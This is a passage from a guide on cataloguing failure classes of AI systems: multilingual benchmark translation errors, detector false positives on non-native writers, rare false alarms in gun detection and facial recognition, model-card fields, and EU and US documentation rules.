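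Accuracy was about six to eight percentage points lower on questions with translation errors, after the researchers allowed for how the models did in English. The errors barely changed which model came first, so they matter little to a buyer choosing between models, but they do matter in a catalogue that compares languages. If 30% of the questions in one language contain such errors, a model's score in that language falls by about two points, more than any of the gaps Anthropic reports for Fable. Some translations are much worse. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), reviewers found only 20% of the questions they sampled from a machine-translated Icelandic science test to be sound.

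Even a perfectly translated test may cover the wrong country. Anthropic's figures come from a translated version of MMLU, an American exam that includes questions on American law and history. Someone writing in Yoruba is more likely to ask about Nigerian law. The joint test had a similar problem. One prompt was a request for help infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Cantonese graders applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016.

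Questions written locally can reveal much larger gaps. For *Global PIQA* (2025), 335 researchers from 65 countries wrote questions about everyday physical tasks in 116 language varieties. Over half the questions in one part of the test refer to local food, customs or other local topics. Leading models did well on average, but their accuracy was up to 37 percentage points lower in some low-resource languages, where guessing would score 50%.

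Native speakers can correct many translation errors, provided they check more than the translations that software flags. *IndicDBBench* (2026), a test of database queries in Indian languages, used software to flag doubtful translations. Two native speakers then compared each flagged translation, and a random sample of the others, with the original, without knowing which had been flagged. A third settled disagreements. The meaning had changed in nearly 40% of the flagged translations and in only 4% to 5% of the rest. But so many translations were unflagged that they contained most of the errors in every language except Marathi.

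After such a review, the team can recompute the scores using only the questions that both reviewers accepted. If the gap between languages remains, bad translation is not the reason. The same reviewers should replace foreign laws, units and names with local ones, and grade a sample of the answers by hand to check the automatic grader.

### AI-text detectors and non-native writers

A person's first language can also matter when they write in English. Schools and journals use detectors that estimate whether a language model wrote a text, and a false positive can lead to an accusation of cheating.

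In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on English essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, a language exam. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) recounts that the detectors labelled a large share of these essays as AI-written but rarely made that mistake with native speakers. The often-quoted figure of nearly 98% is the share of essays that at least one detector flagged, not a typical detector's false positive rate. A likely reason is that many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a limited vocabulary tend to write predictably. Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that its false positive rates differed significantly only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

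Detectors of AI-written text now vary widely in how often they wrongly flag human writing. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT existed. The false positive rate was 0.0% for Binoculars, 17% for MAGE, 25% for Fast-DetectGPT and 100% for one of the simplest methods. Because people had written all the manuscripts, the study could not measure how often the detectors miss AI-written text.

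Native speakers had later edited each manuscript, so Park and colleagues could test whether more natural English reduced false positives. After editing, MAGE's false positive rate fell from 17% to 8%, but Fast-DetectGPT's rose from 25% to 32%. Non-native English therefore does not fully explain the false positives, and authors cannot rely on editing to prevent a false accusation.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, rarely flagged university admissions essays from before ChatGPT. Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when the researchers also counted essays it labelled a mixture of human and AI writing. Even if the overall rate is low, the rate for non-native applicants could still be high. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) found that a single threshold produced very different false positive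 rates for different kinds of text. It concludes that detectors need a separate threshold and test for non-native writers, and that nobody should judge an individual on a short-text detector alone.

### A sample entry

Suppose a clinic in Cairo wants to use Chirp 3 to transcribe conversations between doctors and patients. "Arabic" would be too broad for its catalogue, and the figure for read sentences would be far too optimistic. Egyptian Arabic also has no single standard spelling, so some of the measured errors may be harmless variants. Using the results from Tu and colleagues, the clinic could write:

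> In a 2026 test, Chirp 3 had a word error rate of 43% on YouTube conversations in Egyptian Arabic, compared with an average of 31% across the 12 languages and Arabic varieties the test scored by word. Its error rate on read sentences in Egyptian Arabic was 14%. Some errors may be spelling variants, and a native speaker still needs to check a sample. An Egyptian Arabic speaker should compare a transcript with the recording before anyone relies on it for doses, dates or names. We have not yet tested the clinic's own microphones, older patients, or Arabic mixed with English drug names.

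## Documenting rare false positives

Users notice within a sentence that a speech recogniser gets 43% of words wrong, but rare errors are harder to spot. A gun detector that wrongly flags one camera image in a million looks almost perfect in an ordinary test, yet nearly all of its alarms can be false. For errors this rare, a catalogue needs to state how many false alarms occur over a given amount of use, such as a day or a thousand passers-by, and what triggers them.

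### From one in a million to 18 a day

Suppose a school district runs gun-detection software on 500 cameras for ten hours a day, analysing one image per second from each camera. That makes 500 × 36,000 = 18 million images a day. If the software wrongly flags one image in a million, the district gets 18 false alarms a day, or 3,600 over a 200-day school year. If one real gun passes the cameras each year and the software detects it, the district gets 3,600 false alarms for each true one.

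In general, the number of false alarms per true alarm is

(n × f) / (k × (1 − m))

where n is the number of harmless frames, f the false positive rate, k the number of real guns and m the share of guns that the software misses. Here n is 3.6 billion frames a year and k is 1. Getting better at detecting guns hardly helps, because even a fall in the miss rate from 50% to zero only halves the ratio. To get down to one false alarm per true one, the software could wrongly flag only one frame in 3.6 billion.

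### Counting events instead of frames

This sum counts every flagged frame as a separate alarm. But a student who holds a phone at an odd angle for six seconds appears in six frames, and software that mistakes the phone for a gun in the first will probably make the same mistake in the rest. If false alarms last six frames on average, the 18 flagged frames a day come from three events, or 600 events a year.

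For the same reason, a developer cannot eliminate false alarms by requiring two flagged frames in a row. If frames were independent, that rule would cut false alarms to about one every 280 years. In practice, it removes brief flickers but not the phone, which the detector flags in consecutive frames. Misses also repeat. If frames were independent, a detector that misses a gun in 30% of frames would almost never miss it in ten frames in a row, but a sleeve that covers the gun in one frame probably covers it in all ten.

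Systems merge frames in different ways. NEC's NeoFace, which two British police forces have used to look for wanted people in crowds, ignores a second alert for the same person within 30 seconds, according to Mansfield's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023). Apollo 4, a competitor, logs one "appearance" for each unbroken run of frames showing a person, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). Someone who stands in view for two minutes might cause several alerts in NeoFace but only one in Apollo 4, so an entry should state which rule the system uses.

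The same software can also sound excellent or worrying depending on the unit used. The table assumes three events a day, 10,000 students, and alarms spread evenly among the students.

| Unit | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Frame | 1 flagged in 1,000,000 |
| Camera | 1 in 167 school days |
| Student | 6% chance per school year |
| District | 3 a day |
| Real gun | 600 for each true alarm |

A seller will probably quote the first row, while a parent might care more that a student has about a one in five chance of setting off a false alarm during four years of high school. The rate per camera per day is the most useful for a catalogue, provided the entry also gives the frame rate and daily operating hours. A district with 5,000 similar cameras could then estimate that it would get about 30 false alarms a day.

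### How the length of a watchlist changes the rate

Live face matching compares every passing face with every photograph on a watchlist, so a longer watchlist makes a false match more likely. If one comparison has a small probability p of a false match, comparing a face with N photographs has a probability of about N × p of producing at least one.

Mansfield's study for the National Physical Laboratory reports that NeoFace, at its default threshold, falsely matched about one person in 6,000 with a list of 10,000 photographs, and one in 60,000 with a list of 1,000. With either list, it recognised 89% of passes by people who were on the list. About 38,000 people walked past the cameras on London's Oxford Street on one test day. The longer list would have produced about six false alerts that day, and the shorter one less than one.

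The laboratory calculated both rates from a test with a much longer list. About 400 actors, extras and police cadets walked past police cameras some 4,000 times in total, and the researchers compared the recordings with 178,000 custody photographs. They found 12 false matches, a rate of 0.3%, and divided it by 17.8 to get the rate for a list of 10,000. This is a sensible way to measure a rare error, but the 12 matches came from only seven people. If those seven people are counted as the independent cases, the true rate could be about half or twice the published one, very roughly between one in 12,000 and one in 3,000.

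The newer test of Apollo 4 used the same recordings and gives a rate of one in 5,700 for a list of 18,000. NeoFace's rate of one in 6,000 is for a shorter list, and would be about one in 3,300 for a list of 18,000. Apollo 4's figure comes from seven false alerts set off by three people, so chance could explain the difference between the products.

Campaigners and police disagree about such rates. Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on 'improved' facial recognition* quotes a police director who called the technology precise, and a campaigner who replied that one in 6,000 is nothing to boast about when cameras scan tens of thousands of people a day. In six deployments in 2022, London's police scanned 144,366 people and made eight arrests. At one in 6,000, scanning that many people would produce about 24 false alerts, or three for every arrest. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the police,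 because their watchlists had fewer than 10,000 entries and a correct alert does not always lead to an arrest.

### Finding what sets off the alarms

The simplest way to collect rare false positives is to run the software for a long time on recordings that contain no true case, so that every alarm is false. Suppose the school district does this for 20 days and gets 60 false alarms. If the alarms are independent, the true rate is between 2.3 and 3.9 a day. A single day with three alarms would have been compatible with a rate between 0.6 and 8.8 a day.

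Somebody has to check that the recordings contain no true cases. Among the 178,000 custody photographs, Mansfield's team found four people who were apparently also participants in the test, and removed them because a correct match would have counted as an error. The team also ignored matches with ordinary passers-by, because it could not tell which were correct. For a gun detector, it is enough to inspect the footage around each alarm.

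The next step is to group the alarms by cause and estimate how often each cause occurs without an alarm.

| Cause | False alarms in 20 days | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 24 | 200,000 student-days | 1 in 8,300 |
| Wall painting of a soldier | 11 | one camera | – |
| Umbrella | 10 | 12,000 student-days | 1 in 1,200 |
| Cordless drill | 9 | 600 student-days | 1 in 67 |
| Unexplained | 6 | – | – |

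Phones cause the most alarms only because everyone carries one. Drills are the clearest failure class, and the district could warn its security staff about the corridor outside the workshop. The painting's 11 alarms are one problem with one camera. Setting the software to ignore that part of the camera's view would solve it, but the software would also ignore a real gun held in front of the painting.

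Unexplained false alarms should stay in the record because a later one may reveal what such cases have in common. In a separate part of Mansfield's study, one participant's photographs scored above 0.6 against those of five different people, and the researchers could not find out why. The AI Incident Database groups related events by treating a new event as a "variant" of an earlier one if it has the same causes, harms and AI system.

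Once the team knows the causes, it can build a look-alike test set, a collection of harmless things that resemble the target. For drills, several people might carry various models past a camera 200 times, at different distances and in different grips. If the software flags 1.5% of carries and people carry 30 drills past the cameras on a normal day, the district should expect about one false alarm from drills every two days. It could not estimate the number of alarms from the 1.5% alone.

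The design of the test also matters. Mansfield's participants included identical twins, whose photographs scored as similar to each other as two photographs of the same person usually do. The live system never confused them, but both were on the watchlist, so each twin's own photograph was available as a better match. A test of false alerts would put only one twin on the watchlist and have the other walk past the camera.

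### Three cases and what the operators did

In October 2025, armed police came to a Baltimore County school after software flagged a crisp packet as a gun. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the software, Omnilert, issued its alert at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff had cancelled it by 7:06. The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer at 7:17, and the first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. Simpson (2026) reports in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* that a lawsuit describes officers handcuffing and searching four boys, with several guns drawn.

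"Crisp packets" may be the wrong name for the failure class. Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded that the software had reacted to the student's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers, at an angle, near the hip. But a company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. Testers could separate these explanations by having people hold shiny packets, dull packets and phones, each in several grips.

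The district retrained administrators and its police partners, and accepted the inspector general's recommendations. These included reviewing how many people receive alerts and having staff view them in an app instead of text messages, because someone zooming in on a phone could overlook a cancellation. These measures concern what people do after an alert, so they would not stop the software from flagging another object held the same way. The AI Incident Database lists another reported false alert from Omnilert at Parkville High in November 2025.

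A case from June 2026 has a much clearer trigger. Police in Minnesota surrounded a journalist who was test-driving a Range Rover because roadside cameras made by Flock had repeatedly reported it as stolen. New Jersey plates have two digits printed smaller than the other characters. The police report on a stolen plate, 34 03 DTM, left out the small digits, and Flock's software did not register them either, so it matched the report to the journalist's plate, 34 10 DTM. The cameras were tracking four other cars with similar plates around Minnesota that week, according to the technology blog Techdirt.

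An entry for this failure could specify the vehicles at risk, which are those whose plates differ from a wanted plate only in the small digits. For that one report, up to 99 innocent plates could be at risk. A police officer told the journalist that the alerts would stop only when Los Angeles police corrected their report, and the carmaker began arranging this. The correction would protect drivers with plates like 34 10 DTM, but not those affected by the next report with missing digits.

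Photographs of children raise a harder problem, because an innocent image and a criminal one can look the same. In 2022 the New York Times reported that Google had closed a San Francisco father's account after its software flagged his pictures of his toddler's groin as abuse material. A nurse had asked for the pictures before a video consultation. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google did not restore the account. This failure class, intimate photographs taken for a doctor, is easy to describe but hard to test, because few people would want a technology company to collect such pictures. A children's hospital could perhaps run the software on its own records and report only the counts.

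### False alarms against misses

For rare events, raising the threshold can prevent many false alerts while missing few additional true events. The table shows the National Physical Laboratory's results for Apollo 4. The false alerts come from about 4,000 passes against a list of 180,000, and the last column scales the rate to a list of 18,000.

| Threshold | Passes by listed people recognised | False alerts | Rate, list of 18,000 |
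|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 48 | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 92% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 87% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83% | 0 | below 1 in 20,000 |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 eliminates 46 of the 48 false alerts but lowers the share of listed people recognised by seven percentage points. Even the zero in the last row is compatible with a false-alert rate of up to one in 13,000, by the rule of three.

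British police guidance suggests a false alert rate below one in 1,000. At a threshold of 50 and a list of 18,000, Apollo 4 meets this overall, but its estimated rate for Black women is about one in 375. With a list of 1,800, that rate falls to about one in 3,700, which is within the guidance. Only ten participants had any false alert at that threshold, so the estimates for single groups are rough.

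Thresholds do not carry over between products or versions. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Greater public understanding and oversight still required* (2023) notes that London's police ran ten trials between 2016 and 2019 at a threshold of 0.55, and infers from Mansfield's results that Black people would have fared worse than white people. The inference is plausible, but Mansfield tested a later version of the software, so the size of the difference in those trials is unknown.

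There is less public evidence about how often gun detectors raise false alarms or miss guns. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a system that identified six real firearms in one school district. But a student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software was running and failed to detect the gunman's weapon before the first shots. No court has ruled on the claim. Calculating a miss rate from the six detections would also require the number of guns that went undetected, which is hard to find out. A developer can estimate the miss rate by having staff carry replica guns past the cameras when the school is empty.

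### Does human review make false alarms cheap?

Operators of gun detectors argue that a low threshold is acceptable because a person checks every alert, and looking at a picture is a small burden compared with missing a gun. After the crisp packet alert, Omnilert said that the process had "functioned as intended" by prompting rapid human verification, according to a CNN report held in the AI Incident Database.

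The inspector general's counts give this argument some support. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged in Baltimore County. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. For every 10,000 flags, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required a call to the police. In their lawsuit, the students treat the 1% figure as a false positive rate above 99%, but some of those alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Staff also cancelled the crisp packet alert within two minutes, so that part of the review worked.

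The same case shows how a false alarm can get through human review. Omnilert's monitoring staff had looked at the image and passed it on. The Banner reports that 15 people received the notification, ten of them in the police department, and the principal acted on the original without noticing the cancellation. Review also costs money, and the district budgeted $560,000 a year for the monitoring service, or about $5 per student.

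Reviewers also make mistakes, and they make more of them when there are more false alarms to review. If reviewers in the invented district correctly dismiss 99% of its 600 false alarms a year, six will still bring the police, compared with one real gun. People who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms may also dismiss the real one. The district can measure how often reviewers miss guns by occasionally adding staged pictures of guns to the queue, as airports do with baggage scanners, provided that nobody can forward a staged alert to the police.

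Review works best when the reviewer can get information that the software did not have. A guard who walks over to a student can see that the object is a crisp packet. But a Google reviewer looking at the father's photographs would have seen the same images as the software, but not the nurse's request that explained them. Some schools decide that checking is not worth the trouble. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania, which was helping to train a weapons detector, switched it off after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

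To show the effects of false alarms, an operator should count how many the software flags, how many a reviewer passes on, and how many somebody acts on. In the invented district, these counts might be 600, six and six a year. If guards first walked over to look, the last count might fall to one without any change to the software.

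## Writing the entry

Once a team has measured a failure class, it has to describe it for people who never saw the tests. A warehouse manager reading about the forklift camera wants to know how to protect workers who kneel in the aisles, while an engineer wants to know which images to rerun after the next update. One entry can serve both readers if it has these fields:

| Field | Why readers need it |
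|---|---|
| Trigger condition | To decide whether a new input belongs to the class |
| What goes wrong | Because misses and false alarms call for different precautions |
| Error rate, interval and comparison rate | To see how large the drop is and whether chance could explain it |
| Test data and sample size | To judge whether the test resembles their own site |
| Model version and threshold | Because a change in either can change the rate |
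| Severity | To know the worst plausible result |
| Exposure (how often users meet the condition) | To turn a rate into errors per week |
| Recognition while running | To know whether the system will warn them |
| Workaround | To know what to do today |
| Owner | To know whom to ask |
| Date and status | To know whether the entry still applies |

A failure class with a lower miss rate may deserve attention first if it comes up more often. Suppose forklifts in one warehouse approach crouching workers 50 times a day and partly hidden workers 200 times. At the measured miss rates of 20% and 12%, the camera would fail to warn drivers 10 times a day for crouching workers and 24 times for partly hidden ones. The developer seldom knows these counts for every customer, so the entry should give the miss rate per approach and tell customers to multiply it by their own number of approaches.

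A system can detect some trigger conditions, such as darkness, while it is running. But the forklift camera cannot detect that it has missed a kneeling worker, because its output is the same as for an empty aisle. The workaround then has to depend on people, who might put a cone at the end of the aisle before kneeling. "Use with caution" is not a workaround, because it doesn't tell anyone what to do.

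If the team has no information for a field, it should write "not tested" or "unknown". A reader could take a blank under "workaround" to mean that none exists, that nobody has looked for one, or that the author forgot to fill it in.

### Two published cards

Google's *Object Detection* is a model card for software that finds and labels more than 550 kinds of object in photographs. Google warns that poor or harsh lighting, such as at night or when the subject is lit from behind or from the side, "may degrade model performance". It gives no error rate for any kind of lighting, so a customer cannot tell whether the software misses slightly more objects at night or most of them. The warning also groups these three conditions together, although they need separate tests.

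Other warnings on the card are more useful because a customer can check them before relying on the results. The software needs an object to fill at least 1% of the image, and Google recommends images of at least 300,000 pixels. But the card gives neither a test date nor a model version, and it has two figures, 518 and 547, for how many of the 600 kinds of object in a public test set the model can recognise. If each figure had a date and version beside it, a reader might be able to tell which was current.

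Google's *Face Detection*, a similar card, warns that poorly lit faces "might not be detected", again without giving a rate, although Google did measure detection rates by age, skin tone, gender presentation and face size. The results also show why adjectives are a poor substitute for numbers. Google writes that the detection rate "varies significantly" with face size, where the displayed figures run from 91% to 94%, but calls gaps of under 3% between demographic groups "relatively small".

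Amazon's card for its face-matching service gives precise figures, but only for easy conditions. Amazon last revised the card for the release current on October 30, 2024. iBeta, an outside laboratory, tested the service on six groups defined by skin tone and gender, at a similarity threshold of 95. In the group with the most misses, the service failed to match about one in 3,550 pairs of photographs of the same person (99.97185% were matched correctly). In the group with the most false matches, it wrongly matched about one in 830,000 pairs of photographs of different people (99.99988% were rejected correctly).

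Giving the worst result among the groups is good practice, but AWS doesn't name the worst group or say how many pairs iBeta tested, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. The photographs also had good lighting, no blur and nothing covering the face. AWS says that error rates will probably differ between a phone app that takes well-lit selfies and a doorway camera that takes darker, blurrier pictures. It doesn't give an error rate for the doorway camera, which the operator of a building's entry system needs.

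The false match rate is also measured on single pairs of photographs. If the same rate held for each comparison in a search of 10,000 faces, about 1.2% of searches for someone who isn't among them would return a false match, so an entry for this use should state the size of the collection.

An older AWS card, *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness* (November 2023), comes closer to a full entry. It covers software that checks whether a real person is in front of the camera by flashing coloured lights on the user's screen and looking for their reflection on the face. AWS explains that bright sunlight can make the reflections harder to see, so the software may reject more genuine users outdoors. It suggests asking the user to move or lowering the threshold from 80 or 90 to 50 or 60.

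The card still gives no rejection rate in sunlight. In two laboratory tests at a threshold of 50, the software accepted every attempt by genuine users, 300 in one test and 250 in the other. By the rule of three, the true rejection rate could still be as high as 1% based on the first test or 1.2% based on the second, and higher if each person made several attempts. The second workaround also has a drawback, because AWS recommends a threshold of 80 or 90 for catching sophisticated fakes such as deepfake videos. A complete entry would include how many more fakes get through at 50.

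### The lighting warning as a full entry

The next table rewrites part of Google's lighting warning to cover only people in darkness. Google has published no such results, and every figure, date and version number in the table is invented.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Trigger condition | A person outdoors at night, with about 5 lux of light at the person and no flash |
| What goes wrong | The software does not detect the person |
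| Error rate | Misses 31% of people at 5 lux (interval 27–35%), compared with 8% at 200 lux (6–11%) |
| Test data | 500 volunteers, each photographed standing at 5, 50 and 200 lux, 5 to 15 metres from one model of phone |
| Version and threshold | Version 4.2, threshold 0.5 |
| Severity | Low for sorting holiday photographs; high if a machine moves whenever the software detects nobody |
| Exposure | 3% of all images that customers submit, but about half of those from outdoor security cameras |
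| Recognition while running | Partial: a brightness check flags 90% of the images taken at 5 lux and 4% of those taken at 200 lux |
| Workaround | Light the area to 50 lux, where the miss rate is 9% (7–12%) |
| Owner | Head of the detection team |
| Date and status | Tested October 2026. Open. Backlighting, side lighting and levels between 5 and 50 lux not tested |

A failure's severity depends on the customer's use, which the supplier of a general-purpose detector often doesn't know. The supplier can still describe one use in which the failure is harmless and another in which it is dangerous, and let each customer decide which is closer to its own.

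A table of this size for every failure class would overwhelm readers of a public card. But a public version could be as short as "At night (5 lux), the model misses about 31% of people, compared with 8% in good light. Light the scene to at least 50 lux." This is longer than Google's sentence, but a customer can act on it.

### Ranking entries by severity

A team with forty entries has to decide which to work on first. It can rank them using a formula from failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to find weaknesses in a design. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detectability. The detectability scale is reversed, so a 10 means that people are very unlikely to notice the failure before it does harm. The team then multiplies the three scores to get the risk priority number and ranks the failures by that number.

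The product can put two failures in the wrong order. Suppose the forklift camera also counts the people in each aisle for a weekly traffic report, and sometimes counts one person as two.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts one person as two | 2 | 9 | 9 | 162 |
| Gives no warning of a kneeling worker | 10 | 3 | 5 | 150 |

Under this ranking, the team should fix the counting error before the missing warning. Few people would agree with that order if the counting error took a supervisor ten minutes a week, or about 43 hours over five years, and the missing warning led to one crushed leg in the same period.

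The formula goes wrong because the scores only put outcomes in order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily five times as bad. An occurrence score of 9 might mean several times a day and a score of 3 once a year, which makes the first at least a thousand times as frequent, not three times. The ranking is also fragile. If another engineer gave the missing warning a 6 for detectability, its product would rise to 180 and the order would reverse.

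It is safer to sort the entries by severity first and use the other scores only to order entries of similar severity. A team that has measured error rates and knows the exposure can replace the occurrence score with an expected number of errors, such as the ten crouching and 24 partly hidden workers a day. Scoring is still useful because it makes the team discuss how bad each failure is, how often it happens and who would notice.

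### The NIST draft

A developer who publishes its entries has to fit them into a public document, and a draft standard may influence the format. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) proposes fields for describing models and datasets. NIST published the draft in July, took comments until mid-September, and plans to submit a later version to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards. Any resulting standard would be voluntary.

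Four of the fields for models have a direct bearing on failure classes. Each is optional unless its condition applies.

| Field | Contents | Recommended if |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Technical constraints, such as known failure modes | The provider knows of uses that people are likely to attempt and for which the model is ill suited |
| Performance limitations | Test results that reveal limits | Testing revealed limits that may not be obvious to users |
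| Risk and impact analyses | Known vulnerabilities, risks and impacts, with evidence | Public reports have traced harm to this model or a similar one |
| Incident reports | Incidents involving the model and how they were resolved | The model was in use before this version of the document |

The failure on kneeling workers belongs under "performance limitations", because the camera is meant to warn forklift drivers about people. If customers seemed likely to use the camera to control a robot arm, a warning against that would go under "limitations".

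A provider can leave out a "recommended" field and still claim to follow the standard. Confidence intervals and results for separate groups are always optional. Google's lighting warning would probably be acceptable under "limitations" as it stands, although the general guidance calls for precise information based on evidence. The draft is stricter about datasets, requiring a risk analysis once public reports have traced harm to the dataset or a similar one.

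The draft allows stricter versions. Anyone may write a "profile", a supplement that adds fields or makes existing ones compulsory for a particular context. A group of hospitals could write one that requires every X-ray program to come with miss rates and intervals for portable machines. But the standard would cover only the model, not other parts of the finished system, such as filters on its output. The developer of a gun detector would have to describe elsewhere the people who review its alerts.

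### European and American rules

In the European Union, the AI Act will make some of this information compulsory for systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions for use must include:

- the accuracy to expect, the measures used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it;
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, including through foreseeable misuse;
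- "when appropriate", performance for the specific groups of people on whom the customer will use the system.

The provider must also prepare technical documentation for the authorities. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its contents, which include foreseeable unintended outcomes and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. It also requires accuracy for specific groups, without the qualifier "when appropriate". A provider could therefore report results for these groups to a regulator but not to its customers.

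Article 13 requires the provider to name the circumstances that affect accuracy, but does not expressly require an error rate for each. A provider might argue that "poor light may reduce accuracy" is enough. But the article also requires "complete" and "clear" information, and a customer could reasonably reply that a warning without an error rate is neither.

These duties were to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as certain biometric systems, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for the technical documentation.

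The forklift camera would come under different rules, because the same regulation moved machinery out of the Act's main requirements. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

The regulation also added a duty that applies when another company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes", where relevant to complying with the Act. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that buys a general-purpose detector to build a safety product should look for such a statement before signing the contract.

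The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not finalized its general guidance on documenting AI medical devices. Its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes an example model card, but is marked "Draft – Not for Implementation" and contains only nonbinding recommendations. The FDA put the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance, which is for lower-priority documents. MedDeviceGuide, a trade website, still listed it as a draft in July 2026. The site also lists principles on transparency, including labelling, that the FDA issued with Canadian and British regulators in 2024.

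The FDA has finalized its guidance on the related subject of updates to AI devices. Manufacturers can agree on a plan for future changes with the agency, then make those changes without a new application if the device remains safe and effective. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, such a plan includes requirements for labelling the changes or notifying people about them.

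The FDA is still consulting on devices that use generative AI. In August it issued a discussion paper on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Reuter (2026) reported in November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that the paper had received hundreds of comments. A manufacturer that sells in both markets could reasonably use the Article 13 list for its American instructions too, since the list is more definite than anything the FDA has finalised for AI devices.

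### What to withhold

Some entries would help people who want the system to fail. Amironesei and Dunietz advise leaving out information that would make attacks easier. They acknowledge that some details are useful to both attackers and honest users, and that publishing them needs careful judgement. They expect public documents to contain less information than those for customers or regulators.

In many cases, whether to publish the details of a failure depends on whether someone could trigger it on purpose and would gain from it. Workers can choose to kneel, but none of them gains when a forklift camera misses them, so withholding that entry would only endanger people. Someone carrying a gun into a school can choose how to hold it and does gain if the detector misses it. A public entry could include a warning that the detector misses more guns when they are partly covered and that schools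 should not rely on it alone. The exact angles and coverings belong in a confidential version for the developer's engineers and perhaps a regulator.

There is a good argument for telling users about such weaknesses anyway. A determined attacker may find a weakness by trial and error, while a school that doesn't know about it has no reason to post a guard at the door. Secrecy also lets sellers cite security when they want to hide a poor result. The AWS liveness card explains which thresholds suit which kinds of fake. This tells attackers something about the software's weak points, but customers could not choose a sensible threshold without it.

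The argument is strongest when users can act on the warning. If they have no workaround and the developer can fix the weakness within weeks, a short delay may protect them better, as it does for many security flaws in ordinary software. The developer should set a publication date when it decides to wait, because otherwise the entry can stay secret for years if the repair is slow. In the meantime, it can still publish an overall failure rate that includes the undisclosed errors, so that nobody buys the product based on a figure that omits them.

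## Deciding whether and how to deploy

The forklift camera's developer knows that the camera misses 20% of people who are crouching or kneeling, and still has to decide whether to sell it. The developer can delay the launch, repair the model, limit the conditions in which customers may use the camera, change the detection threshold, have people review the affected cases, warn users, or accept the failure. Most products need a combination of these. This developer might start a repair and, until it is ready, tell warehouses to close an aisle before anyone crouches or kneels in it.

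### The possible responses

Delay makes most sense when an error could do severe harm and users cannot prevent it. But during a delay, people go without the product's benefits. If carmakers had held back automatic braking until it worked on unlit roads, drivers would have done without a feature that already helped in daylight. The developer should therefore compare the camera with what warehouses would otherwise use, which may be only a mirror and a careful driver. It should also allow for drivers becoming less careful once they have a camera. A delay needs a stated end, such as a miss rate below 8% on a new set of kneeling workers, so that the launch date depends on the camera's performance rather than on impatience to launch.

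A repair is the only response that removes the weakness itself. The developer could retrain the model on more photographs of kneeling workers, but retraining can change the output for any input, so it can cause new failures. The retrained model might mistake a low pallet with a jacket on it for a kneeling worker, and drivers who hear an alarm at every such pallet may switch the camera off.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that methods for stopping language models from writing abusive text also made the models worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority groups. The methods relied on data in which both tended to be labeled "toxic".

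A repair can also lead people who have learned when to trust the old version to trust the new one in the wrong cases. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that users can become less accurate for this reason even when the new model is more accurate. After a repair, the developer should rerun the tests for every entry in the catalogue and tell customers what got worse.

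Limiting the operating conditions, as with the rule against relying on the camera below 20 lux, lets most customers have the product now. Such a limit works only if somebody notices when conditions fall outside it. American regulators are investigating this problem in Teslas. Limits can also exclude the people who most need the service. Switching off a helpline chatbot in Swahili protects Swahili speakers from wrong answers, but leaves them without help unless the helpline also gives them a person to call.

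Changing the threshold takes minutes and is easy to undo, but it trades misses against false alarms on every input, including those the model handled well. If a lower threshold halved the number of kneeling workers the model missed but raised false alarms from two a shift to fifteen, drivers might start to ignore all the alarms. Being easy to undo is also a weakness, because anyone who dislikes the new setting can press for the old one.

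Passing cases to people is suitable when the decision can wait and the system can identify which cases are risky. The forklift camera meets neither condition, because the driver needs a warning within a second or so and the camera can't detect when it has missed somebody.

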